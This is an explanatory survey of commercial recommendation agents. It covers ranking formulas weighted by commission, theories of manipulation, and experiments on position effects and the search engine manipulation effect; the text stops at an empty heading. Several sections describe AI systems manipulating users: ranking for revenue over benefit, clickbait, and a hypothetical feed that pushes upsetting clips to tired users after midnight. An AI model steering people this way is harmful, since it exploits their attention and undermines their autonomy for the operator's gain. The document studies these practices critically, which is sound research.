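# Non-neutral recommendation agents and the manipulation of user choice on online platforms

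## What a non-neutral recommendation agent is, and when its steering is manipulation

A recommendation agent is software that selects, orders or describes options for a user. Shops, search engines, video sites, news feeds and travel sites use these agents because their catalogues hold far more than anyone can look through. The company that runs the agent, called its operator, sets its objective, which is the quantity it maximises, such as clicks, watch time, purchases or revenue. An agent is non-neutral when this objective depends on which option the user chooses. A site that earns commission on bookings runs a non-neutral agent, and so does a video site that sells advertising by the minute watched. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers study how far such objectives pull people's choices away from what would serve them, and what to do about it.

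Suppose a traveller searches a hotel site for a room in Lisbon on a Friday night. There are 400 rooms free, she will look at ten of them, and the site has to put some room at the top. It earns more from some hotels than from others, and it has records of what she and millions of other people clicked on before. None of this is a trick in itself, since she needs a shorter list, the hotels need guests and the site needs income. But the order will affect what she books. Steering is any influence that moves her choice towards what the operator prefers, whether or not she loses by it. Manipulation is steering that is wrongful because of how it works, and philosophers disagree about which features make it wrongful.

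### The loop between agent and user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes this kind of interaction as a loop. The agent picks one of its available actions, which here is a set of rooms to show, their order, and the photographs, prices and labels that go with them. The user then clicks, books, scrolls on or leaves. Her response determines the agent's reward and gives the agent information about what she knows and likes, which it adds to its model of her before the cycle repeats.

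For the agent's choice of action they use the standard formula of expected utility:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

a* = the action a in A for which EU(a, sᵢ) is highest

- A is the set of actions open to the agent, and a is one of them, such as "list the Riverside room first".
- sᵢ is the state of things when the agent acts. The traveller has typed in her dates and is waiting for results.
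- sⱼ is one of the states that may follow: she books the Riverside, she books another room, she leaves.
- P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability, according to the agent's model, that sⱼ will follow if the agent takes action a in state sᵢ.
- U(a, sⱼ) is the value of that outcome measured by the agent's objective. The word "utility" does not imply that the software feels anything.
- Σⱼ adds up the products over all possible outcomes, so EU is the average value of an action, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The agent takes a*, the action with the highest average.

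Some invented figures make this concrete. They leave out the chance that she books a room further down the list.

| Room | Worth to her | Price | Her surplus | Commission | Chance she books it if it comes first | Expected commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | €120 | €60 | €60 | €9 | 12% | €1.08 |
| Old Town | €150 | €100 | €50 | €15 | 11% | €1.65 |
| Riverside | €170 | €140 | €30 | €28 | 8% | €2.24 |

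If U is commission, the agent lists the Riverside first, although she is least likely to book it and would gain least from it. If U is 1 for any booking and 0 otherwise, it lists the Station room first. The agent makes the same predictions about her in both cases, so the order differs only because the objective does.

Real agents seldom calculate like this. As Burr and colleagues point out, most learn shortcuts that estimate an action's reward directly, without listing every outcome. Some learn by A/B testing, in which the operator shows two versions of a page to two random groups and keeps the one that earns more. Others use bandit algorithms, which mostly repeat what has worked but occasionally try new options. The designer chooses U and holds it fixed, while the agent learns to predict what people will do. An agent can therefore find a very effective way of getting bookings that nobody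 at the company designed or could easily explain.

The loop also carries less information than it appears to, because a click shows that something was attractive enough to click on but not why. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment, on which Cristianini had worked, that trained a simple model on the most-clicked stories of six news outlets, including the BBC. When the researchers used the preferences inferred from BBC readers to rank 33 outlets, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that agents trained on clicks may be learning what people cannot resist rather than what they want. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since the model saw only headlines and short descriptions and captured the average taste of a group. But it does show that the preferences inferred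 from clicks can differ from a person's considered choice of news outlet.

### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Most systems work in stages. The operator collects data about the user, then the agent gathers candidates from the catalogue, scores them, and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Zhu (2026), in *Position*, stresses that the operator has already decided a great deal before ranking starts, because a room left out of the candidate set cannot appear at any rank. Zhu would have a personal agent select the candidates, working for the user and gathering evidence from several sources.

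Recommendation agents rely largely on two methods to predict what a user will like, both explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023). Collaborative filtering finds people who behaved alike in the past and assumes they will continue to do so. If travellers who booked the same three hotels as our traveller also liked the Old Town, the Old Town's score goes up for her. The agent needs no information about the hotel itself, but it needs plenty of data on past behaviour, so it does badly with new users (the cold start problem). Content-based filtering compares the features of items instead. If she has booked small hotels near a river, the agent recommends another one. Large services such as Netflix and Amazon combine the two methods. A third method is to ask users what they want, as a rental site does when it has people enter a maximum price and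 a minimum size.

A recommendation score depends on more than how much the user is predicted to like an item. Zhang (2026) gives examples in *The Limits of Recommender Systems*. Amazon says that its search rankings take account of price, delivery speed and return rates. In 2011 eBay gave a prominent spot on its product pages to the cheapest offer from a top-rated seller, and during a 2024 sale the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo reportedly gave extra weight to products whose sellers had cut their prices. In advertising, the score directly includes the operator's revenue. According to Burr and colleagues, Google's system combines the price an advertiser will pay for a click with the probability that the particular user will click.

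The lawyer Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, write down a very simple scoring rule that shows what such choices amount to:

score = v − α × p

Here v is the operator's estimate of what the offer is worth to this user, p is the offer's price, and α ≥ 0 sets how heavily price counts against the offer. With α = 0, the agent ranks by estimated worth alone, and the Lisbon rooms appear in the order Riverside, Old Town, Station. With α = 1, it ranks by the user's surplus, and the order reverses.

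The rule can also be interpreted as weighting the buyer's gains against the seller's. Suppose the buyer's surplus has a weight of λ, the seller's surplus has a weight of 1 − λ, and every room costs its hotel the same to provide. Ranking by the weighted sum is then equivalent to setting α = 2 − 1/λ. If only the buyer counts, λ and α are both 1. If buyer and seller count equally, α is 0, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If the seller counts for more, α is negative, and a higher price moves a room up the list.

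### Why no order is neutral, and what to compare it with

No ranking is neutral, so bias can't be found by comparing a ranking with a neutral one. Alphabetical order favours hotels whose names begin with A, and cheapest-first order favours hotels that keep the room rate low and charge for breakfast. Random order would make the traveller look through hundreds of rooms that don't suit her. Burr and colleagues adopt a point from the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that anyone who presents a choice has to present it somehow, and that the presentation affects what people pick. Franck and Peitz similarly argue from economics that users come to the site partly for its selection and ordering, so an unfiltered list is the wrong benchmark.

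An agent's objective, however, can be neutral. A site that charged travellers a flat yearly fee, and earned the same whatever room they booked, would still have to list one hotel first, but it would have no stake in which one.

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares recommendations with an independent-advice benchmark, the ranking an adviser would give who cared only about the user's interest. In the Lisbon example, this adviser ranks by surplus and puts the Station room first. The bias is the distance between that ranking and the one on the screen. The benchmark is clear in concept but hard to compute, because nobody observes what a room is worth to a traveller and the operator estimates it largely from clicks, which have the weakness already described.

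Sellers complicate this further because they respond to whatever rule the operator adopts. Zhang models a market in which a platform commits to a rule that rewards some mixture of quality and low prices, and sellers then set their prices. In this model, industry profit is highest when the rule rewards only quality, while consumers do best when sellers make no profit. An operator that ranks for millions of travellers therefore helps set the prices that an adviser to one traveller can take as given.

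Operators have many reasons to depart from the benchmark. Franck and Peitz count fifteen objectives besides independent advice.

| What the operator is after | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Value now | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Value later | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
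| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

A hotel site could fill its top row with rooms that earn it a high commission, apartments it owns, or listings whose owners paid for the position. It could also use the row to show more expensive rooms to travellers who seem willing to pay, or an unusual room to find out whether a traveller likes that sort of thing. Less obviously, it might protect its role as the gateway to bookings by pushing down hotels that offer a lower price on their own websites.

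Several entries in the table can work in the user's favour. A site that learns her tastes can give her a better list next time, and a site that removes fraudulent listings protects her. Different objectives can also show the traveller the same page. The Riverside could come first because it pays the most commission, because it bought the spot, or because the agent ranks by worth and ignores price.

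### Ways of moving a choice

The expected-utility formula describes the traveller as well as the agent. She too has possible actions A, beliefs P about their consequences, and values U. Burr and colleagues classify the ways an agent can influence her by which part of this calculation they affect.

An agent coerces by changing A, either removing an action or attaching a condition to it, as when a site withholds its content until the user watches an advertisement or hands over personal data. The three authors admit that the boundaries of coercion are unclear, and mention a German antitrust case about whether Facebook's popularity and people's fear of being left out forced users to accept its data terms.

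In deception, A stays the same but the user misjudges the payoffs. Clickbait is their standard example. The reader chooses sensibly given the headline, and the agent gets its click, but the reader gets nothing she came for. A hotel photograph that crops out a nearby motorway would also mislead the user about the payoff.

Burr and colleagues classify all remaining influence on a single decision as persuasion, which they divide into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent offers something that raises both the user's utility and its own, such as a good room that earns the site a commission. The agent models what the user values without adopting it as a goal, so the user's gain is a means to the operator's. Offering a discount is also trading, because it openly changes the payoffs.

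Nudging leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged and works through the mental shortcuts people use when they are short of time and attention. Examples include the order of options on a page, pre-ticked boxes, and notes on what other guests chose. Agents can tailor these nudges to the individual. Burr and colleagues cite online studies with 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. They add that most companies at the time relied on cruder methods, such as defaults.

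Long exposure may also change P or U themselves. A reader who sees mostly one side of an argument may come to think that nearly everyone agrees with it. If a feed rewards someone at unpredictable intervals, they may come to want the feed itself. Burr and colleagues call these second-order effects and say that the evidence on addiction was insufficient in 2018. There is a separate literature on whether learning systems have a built-in tendency to cause such preference shifts.

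The scheme separates mechanisms well, though a single act often falls under several headings. Whether "Only one room left" is a nudge or a deception depends on whether it is true. A page that shows ten rooms out of 400 helps the traveller, nudges her by the order of the list and, in practice, removes the other 390 rooms from her A. The scheme also doesn't distinguish wrong influences from acceptable ones. A fitness tracker that nudges its owner to bed at the hour she chose uses the same sort of shortcut as a site that nudges her into a more expensive room.

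### When steering becomes manipulation

One widely held view among philosophers is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend this view for the online world in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They call an influence hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. The manipulator exerts this influence intentionally, by finding and using weaknesses in how she makes decisions. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they happen in the open, so someone who is offered a discount or threatened with a gun knows what is going on. Manipulation may cost its victims money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, because the victim acts on someone else's reasons while believing the decision is her own.

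Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks this picks out the wrong feature, because some manipulation is open. In one example, a father tells his grown daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She sees exactly what he is doing, but cancels the trip out of guilt. In Klenk's online example, Zaire, who advises companies on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly why they appear, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

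His other objection, which doesn't rely on examples, is that if manipulation must be hidden, an act stops being manipulation once its target sees through it. Whether a salesman is manipulating a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is. This shifts responsibility onto victims and encourages governments to educate the public while leaving manipulators alone. A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that Zaire faces an open temptation, which she can weigh like any other, and that people should call this something other than manipulation. That reply is consistent, but it excludes many cases that most people would readily call manipulation.

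Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person or company manipulates someone when it aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. A salesman may sincerely believe that the car suits his customer and still manipulate her, if he would have used the same line whether or not it helped her see why. Klenk suggests that app designers apply a similar test by asking whether they would have sent a reminder to meditate even if it did nothing to show users why meditating is worthwhile. If they would have, because reminders raise engagement, the reminder is manipulative by his definition.

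Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four things to examine rather than a single definition of manipulation. They are interested in systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence a user in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram of causes: an incentive to affect a user's mood exists if a path runs from the system's action through her mood to its reward. The system may still fail to act on the incentive, for instance because it has too little data.
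- **Intent.** This makes no claim about minds. It asks whether one can describe the system as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. One sign is that it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** One definition asks whether she would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action. The trouble is the comparison. "Without" could mean a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first with no scoring, or a random feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all.

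If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, it counts a system as a manipulator even when the system does something harmful only once, while trying options at random. Including intent means that someone has to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do so.

A hypothetical video feed whose objective is watch time shows where the accounts disagree. The agent has learned from millions of sessions that people still scrolling after midnight are less likely to stop, and that short, upsetting clips keep them watching longest. So it shows more of those clips after midnight. The clips are what they appear to be. One user watches until 2 a.m. most nights and usually regrets it the next morning. In the first version of the case, nobody at the company has noticed the pattern. In the second, engineers find it and keep it because watch time is up. In the third, the company also puts a plain notice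 in the app explaining what the feed does after midnight and why, and the user reads it.

| Account | Nobody has noticed | Engineers know and keep it | Users know too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No: hidden, but nobody intends it | Yes | No |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes, if the operator wants people to watch and does not care by what means | Yes | Yes |
| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive present, covertness high, intent and harm open | The same, and the designers now share the intent | Incentive remains, covertness falls away |

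The left-hand column matters most for learning agents, which typically produce patterns that nobody ordered. A view that requires an intention hardly applies to such a pattern until someone looks at the data, which gives a company a reason not to look. Klenk's definition applies to the earlier decision to reward watch time from any source. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) goes further and separates manipulating from being manipulated. Behaviour is manipulated, he argues, when an injustice explains it in the right way, and a technology can bring that about without having any intentions. Our user could then be a victim of manipulation even if nobody at the company was a manipulator. But someone must first show that the midnight clips violate something she is owed, and people who disagree about the feed are likely to disagree about that.

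In the right-hand column, the notice means that the company is not manipulating the user on the hidden-influence view, even if she goes on watching until two. Carroll and colleagues also lean towards requiring covertness, reasoning that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But coercion fits this case badly, because although the user dislikes what the feed does, she can close the app, and the feed has taken away none of her options. Klenk's account gives the more natural answer here, that the notice makes no difference, because the agent still selects the same clips for the same reason.

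A drawback of Klenk's definition is that it covers a great deal of ordinary selling. Shops put high-margin wine at eye level and waiters mention the dessert, and few of them care whether their method shows customers a reason to buy. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and says that manipulation need not be wrong, since parents manage small children in the same way. His position is coherent, but calling something manipulative then no longer implies that it is wrong, and we need a separate theory to say when careless influence is objectionable.

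Carroll and colleagues argue that people often want these systems to steer them, in reply to writers who would class every intentional influence as manipulation. A tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises is meant to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it did not. A person can also ask a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that nobody decides free of outside influence. A list that cuts 400 rooms to ten suitable ones can leave a tired traveller better able to act on her own reasons than the full catalogue would.

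They also say this defence fails when a system overrides what the user wants, or moves her by means she would not have endorsed given enough time and attention. Even a failed attempt can wrong her. An experienced user who never falls for clickbait keeps her autonomy, but the designers have still treated her as someone to exploit. By this standard the midnight feed is hard to defend, since the user regrets the result and the method depends on her being tired. The hotel site is a less clear case. The traveller can see every price, and if she books the Riverside over the Station room she gives up €30 of surplus, as shoppers often do. Whether the site manipulates her depends largely on whether she takes the order of the list as advice.

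## How rank and prominence turn into choices

A site can change which of the 400 Lisbon rooms the traveller books by changing their order, without removing any from the list. Her attention is limited, and each further room takes time to find and read about and may not be better than the ones she has already seen, so she stops early. In 67 percent of the Manhattan hotel searches described in *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), people looked no further than the first page of results. The traveller may also assume that a room is at the top because it is good.

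A position effect is the extra attention or choices an option gets only because of its place on the list. It is hard to measure because sites try to put good options near the top. If the first hotel gets the most bookings, the reason could be its position, its quality or both.

### The click model

People who build ranking systems usually start from what they call the examination hypothesis. A user first looks at a position, and only then decides whether to click on what she finds there. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) traces the idea to eye-tracking studies, which suggested that people are less likely to look at lower results. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

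P(click) = P(user looks at position k) × P(item appeals to her once seen)

The first factor depends only on the position, and the second depends only on the item and the search. Suppose 80 percent of travellers look at position 1 and 20 percent look at position 5. The Riverside has an appeal of 0.3, meaning 30 percent of those who see it would click. The Station has an appeal of 0.5.

| Order | Clicks on the Riverside | Clicks on the Station | Total per 100 travellers |
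|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside first, Station fifth | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 34 |
| Station first, Riverside fifth | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | 46 |

When the Riverside is on top, it gets more than twice as many clicks as the other hotel, even though it is less appealing. An agent that learned from raw clicks would rate the Riverside as the hotel travellers prefer and keep it on top. To correct for this, the operator can divide each hotel's click rate by the share of people who looked at it: 24/80 recovers the Riverside's 0.3, and 10/20 recovers the other hotel's 0.5. But the operator has to know those shares, and they vary. The 2010 paper found that position matters more for some kinds of search than for others.

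The basic formula also leaves out trust. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a model in which people sometimes click on a high result against their preferences because they trust the ranking, and cites evidence that this model is more accurate. If one in ten travellers who see the Riverside at the top but don't like it click anyway, its share rises from 24 percent to 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 29.6 percent.

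### Random order at Expedia

The best way to separate the effect of position from that of quality is to shuffle the list. Expedia, the online travel agent, did this for some of its customers between November 2012 and June 2013 and later released the data for a programming competition. Ursu's dissertation, which became a journal article in 2018, was the first work to use the data to measure position effects. The data cover 166,036 searches, and Expedia listed the hotels in random order in 31 percent of them. In those searches, the hotels at the top were on average no better than the ones at the bottom, so any difference in clicks came from position.

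The average hotel on a random list got a click in about 4 percent of searches. Hotels in the first five places got clicks 6.2 percentage points more often than hotels from 21st place down, and hotels in places six to ten got them 2.7 points more often.

Position made no measurable difference to what people did after clicking. In the searches with randomly ordered results, about 7 percent of clicks ended in a booking, and the rate for the top five places was within 0.01 percentage points of the rate below 20th place, with a margin of error of about half a point. Hotels near the top sold more rooms only because more people opened their pages. Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The higher booking rate came from better hotels being ranked near the top, but someone who had only those data would have mistaken it for an effect of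 position.

Ursu then asked why people click near the top. On most result pages, Expedia reserved certain places, including the fifth, for an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place on the screen, although it was still fifth among the hotels. If people clicked on high hotels only because they expected them to be better, the move shouldn't have affected the hotel's clicks, but it lost about two percentage points of them. Ursu concludes that rank works through the effort of searching and not through expected quality. This single test shows that effort matters, but it doesn't rule out that expectations matter too. The estimate is also only just distinguishable from zero, and some people may have clicked on the advertisement instead, which the data don't record.

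Ursu estimates that one place on the list is worth $2.64 on average, for rooms that cost about $160 a night. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, went as high as $35. However, Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit people who saw a random list and left without clicking.

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) uses the same 51,510 random searches to examine which hotels gain most from a high place. Cheaper hotels gained more than expensive ones, and hotels that people found attractive overall gained more than unattractive ones. Greminger explains that people find hotels by scrolling and can't choose one they never reach, however good it is. The click model gives the same pattern. Moving from fifth to first gains the Station 30 percentage points and the Riverside only 18. This limits steering somewhat, because an operator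 that gives its best place to an unappealing room wastes much of the attention that place attracts.

### Rank on Reddit

People on a social media feed aren't searching for anything in particular, so position might matter less. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 American users of Reddit, a site where people post and vote in topic communities called subreddits. Each participant saw three screenshots of the site's "popular" page, each showing ten posts, and had two minutes per screenshot to pick one to three posts to read. The researchers rotated the posts so that each one appeared at every rank across participants but kept the same neighbours.

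Participants picked the post in first place 628 times and the post in tenth place 426 times. After adjusting for the posts and participants' interests, the odds of selection (the chance that someone picks a post divided by the chance that they don't) were about 40 percent lower in places six to ten than in first place. Yet only 4.6 percent of participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 94 percent named the content.

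Participants also rated posts for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Rank had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. Like the Expedia data, this suggests that a high rank makes people notice an option but doesn't make them think better of it. But all the posts had reached the top of Reddit, and rank might raise ratings more for weak posts that people find hard to judge.

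### From clicks to opinions

Unlike hotel listings, search results about a politician can change what the reader thinks. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the first four, Americans read briefly about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about the two. One group saw pro-Gillard pages at the top of the results, another saw pro-Abbott pages at the top, and a control group saw a balanced order. Everyone could open all 30 pages. Afterwards, they said again whom they would vote for.

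The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with three real candidates and people who had not yet voted. It had no control group.

The main measure was "vote manipulation power" (VMP), the proportional increase in the number of people in the biased groups who supported the candidate their search results favoured. If x people supported that candidate before the search and x′ did afterwards, then VMP = (x′ − x)/x. The last column below instead divides x′ − x by the total number of people in the biased groups.

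| Experiment | People in biased groups | Supporters of the favoured candidate | VMP | Net gain, share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| US 2, bias lightly masked | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
| US 3, bias better masked | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| US national, same mask as US 3 | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 4% |

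Epstein and Robertson masked the bias by moving one page favouring the other candidate up to third or fourth place. In the first experiment, 75 percent of people in the biased groups showed no sign of noticing the bias. The share was 100 percent in the third experiment and 99.5 percent in India.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Zweig argues that these results are real but heavily exaggerated. She objects that VMP combines shifts towards opposing candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She estimates the effect in India at 2 to 4 percent of all voters, depending on the candidate. VMP is a reasonable measure of how much a candidate's support grows, but Epstein and Robertson also wrongly describe it as the proportion of undecided voters whom rankings can sway. When two candidates start with equal support, the net share of these voters who change sides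 is half the VMP, and with three candidates it is about a third.

Zweig's criticism of the most quoted figures is stronger. The often repeated "80 percent" comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the national experiment, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find a few extreme results by chance. Epstein and Robertson also raise the Indian figure to 19.8 percent by removing 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They reason that a search company could identify such people and leave them alone, but removing the people on whom a treatment backfired will make any treatment look stronger.

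Zweig also complains that the analysis made little use of the control group as a baseline, but the effect remains when that group is included. In the national experiment, 54 percent of the control group favoured Gillard after searching, against 70 percent of those whose results favoured her and 33 percent of those whose results favoured Abbott. That is a large effect from an average of five minutes' reading, but the participants had barely heard of either candidate and voted again straight away.

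Epstein and Robertson calculate that if 80 percent of voters are online, 10 percent of those are undecided and VMP is 25 percent, biased rankings could overturn a margin of 2 percent. The arithmetic works for a two-candidate race because each person who changes sides moves the gap by two votes. They assume that the effect lasts until polling day, but admit that it may be temporary.

Later experiments replicated the effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election with people in 39 countries and measured a VMP of 39.0 percent. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans without strong views and found increases of 25.0 percent on artificial intelligence, 30.9 percent on fracking and 17.8 percent on whether people are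 born gay. Epstein led both studies and used much the same procedure, so they are better evidence that his result can be repeated than that it holds under other conditions.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) investigated why rank affects opinions. An exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine. The order in which they read the arguments may not be what changes their minds, according to the study's results. If so, rank affects opinions much as it affects hotel bookings, by determining which pages people open.

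### Defaults, featured offers, badges and ratings

Operators can also make an option prominent by making it the default, which is what the user gets by doing nothing. Examples are a pre-ticked breakfast option and the order in which a list first appears. Users can usually change the order, but most do not. In the Manhattan data, 32 percent of searches involved sorting or filtering.

A platform can feature a single offer with no runner-up beside it, as eBay did when it gave one seller the prominent spot on each product page. Search engines do something similar with featured snippets, short answers taken from one web page and displayed above the other results. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that the users they studied tended to move towards the snippet's position on debated topics such as school uniforms. These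 users also adopted the snippet's way of weighing the question in their own arguments.

Badges and displayed ratings mainly affect how appealing an item is once someone has seen it. In Expedia's random lists, hotels marked as on promotion had a click rate 1.2 percentage points higher than similar hotels at the same price, and a booking rate per click 1.0 point higher. Position had no effect on bookings per click. Each extra point on the five-point review score was associated with a booking rate per click 0.6 points higher. But Expedia randomised only the positions, so these figures can't separate the effect of a label or score from that of a good deal or a good hotel. Chan and colleagues randomised whether people saw the number of upvotes and comments on each Reddit post, and found no detectable difference. The posts were all popular already, so people may have learned little from the numbers.

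### Where the effect weakens

Position matters less to people who know what they want. On Reddit, the odds of selection were 40 percent higher for posts on a topic that interested the participant and about 110 percent higher for posts from a subreddit they visited often, which easily outweighs a drop to the bottom of the page. In the national voting experiment, vote manipulation power was 38.7 percent among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 percent among those who knew more. Voters' greater familiarity with the candidates may also partly explain why the effect was much smaller in India. In a 2026 book-shopping experiment, top placement alone had little effect.

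People can also resist a biased ranking. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) gave 257 people the same 40 search results on a debated topic, in either a balanced or a biased order. Those who got a biased order tended to read more material that opposed their own view, but 19 percent of users abandoned the search. The study suggests they were probably reacting against what they saw.

Warnings help if they are specific. In the 2017 experiments, a banner saying which candidate the results favoured cut VMP from 39.0 to 22.1 percent, and the banner plus labels on each result cut it to 13.8 percent. In the earlier national experiment, the 120 people who noticed the bias without a warning shifted towards the favoured candidate at least as much as everyone else, perhaps because they trusted the search engine enough to take its bias as a point in the candidate's favour. Epstein and colleagues found that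 only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect completely, a method with no equivalent for a list of 400 hotels.

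## Ranking by commission, paid placement and ownership

A high place on a list brings a hotel more bookings, so hotels will pay for one, and the site that hands out the places can earn money by doing so. The scoring rule in Franck and Peitz, a room's estimated worth minus a weight times its price, leaves the site's earnings out. Adding a term for them gives:

score = v − α × p + β × r

Here r is the operator's revenue if the user books, and β ≥ 0 is the weight the operator puts on that revenue. With α set to 1, v − p is the traveller's net benefit. Suppose hotel A gives her a net benefit of €20 and pays the site a €5 commission, while hotel B gives her €17 and pays €12. Hotel A then scores 20 + 5β and hotel B scores 17 + 12β, so B ranks higher when β is more than 3/7, or about 0.43.

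| Weight on commission (β) | Score of A | Score of B | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17 | A |
| 0.25 | 21.25 | 20 | A |
| 3/7 | 22.14 | 22.14 | Tie |
| 1 | 25 | 29 | B |
| 2 | 30 | 41 | B |

An operator with weight β will give up as much as β euros of the traveller's benefit to earn one more euro of commission. At β = 3/7, that is about 43 cents. Two hotels switch order when β equals the difference in their net benefit to the traveller divided by the difference in their commissions, so a hotel that is only slightly worse for her can rank above a better one even when β is small.

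The ranking can also change abruptly. The Station, Old Town and Riverside rooms in Lisbon gave the traveller a surplus of €60, €50 and €30 and paid commissions of €9, €15 and €28. At β = 1.5 the list still ranks them in that order, as an independent adviser would. At β = 1.7 the order is reversed. The Old Town room, which is in the middle on both surplus and commission, doesn't come first at any weight.

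### Why platforms steer, and who pays for it

In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien (2011) model a platform that earns money when consumers visit stores, and ask when it would send a consumer to another store before the one it knows she prefers. A consumer who reaches her preferred store at once may leave after one visit, but with a detour the platform can earn revenue from two visits. Some consumers foresee the detour and stay away, so the platform trades traffic for revenue per visitor. The platform may also divert consumers to influence prices it doesn't control, because the amount of diversion affects which consumers reach a store and therefore what price the store sets.

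Sellers can respond with higher commissions. In Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright's model in *Intermediation and Steering* (2022), sellers choose both their price and the commission they offer to an intermediary that advises consumers. They bid up commissions to win the recommendation and pass the cost on through higher prices. The revenue-weighted score helps to explain why. If a hotel raises both its commission and its price by €1, it keeps the same amount from each booking, and its score changes by β − 1. When β is above 1, the hotel can therefore move up the list by charging more. If its rivals do the same, the original order returns and every traveller pays more. Only the loss of customers who won't pay the higher price limits these increases.

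Many sites charge a percentage of the price, and this has an effect of its own. If the site takes a share t of the price, then r = t × p, and the rule becomes:

score = v − (α − βt) × p

With α = 1, a commission of 20 percent and β = 2, a hotel's price counts against it in the ranking only 0.6 times as heavily as it does for the traveller. At β = 5, price has no effect on the ranking. Hotels therefore gain less rank by cutting their prices and have less reason to do so. *Optimal Recommendation System with Competing Sellers* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021) finds the same result in a model where the platform takes a commission on sales and so has a stake in sellers' profits. The platform's recommendations soften competition and raise prices, even though it also puts some weight on consumers' satisfaction.

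Biased recommendations can leave consumers better or worse off. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, 2019) shows that the effect depends on whether sellers gain or lose by treating consumers well. A hotel that raises its price earns more per guest but leaves the guest worse off, so their interests conflict. When an intermediary favours such a seller, the seller uses its advantage to offer a worse deal. But a news site funded by advertising may earn more per reader if it improves its articles. If the intermediary sends it extra readers, it has more reason to pay for those improvements, and readers can end up better off than they would be with unbiased advice. Hotel booking and most retail look more like the first case, since price is the main thing sellers can change quickly.

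Selling positions as advertising gives an operator another reason to depart from the best list. Franck and Peitz point out that an operator can make paid positions more valuable by making its unpaid results worse. A hotel that already comes second on merit has little reason to buy the top position, but one that the site has moved down to page three may have to.

### What holds steering back

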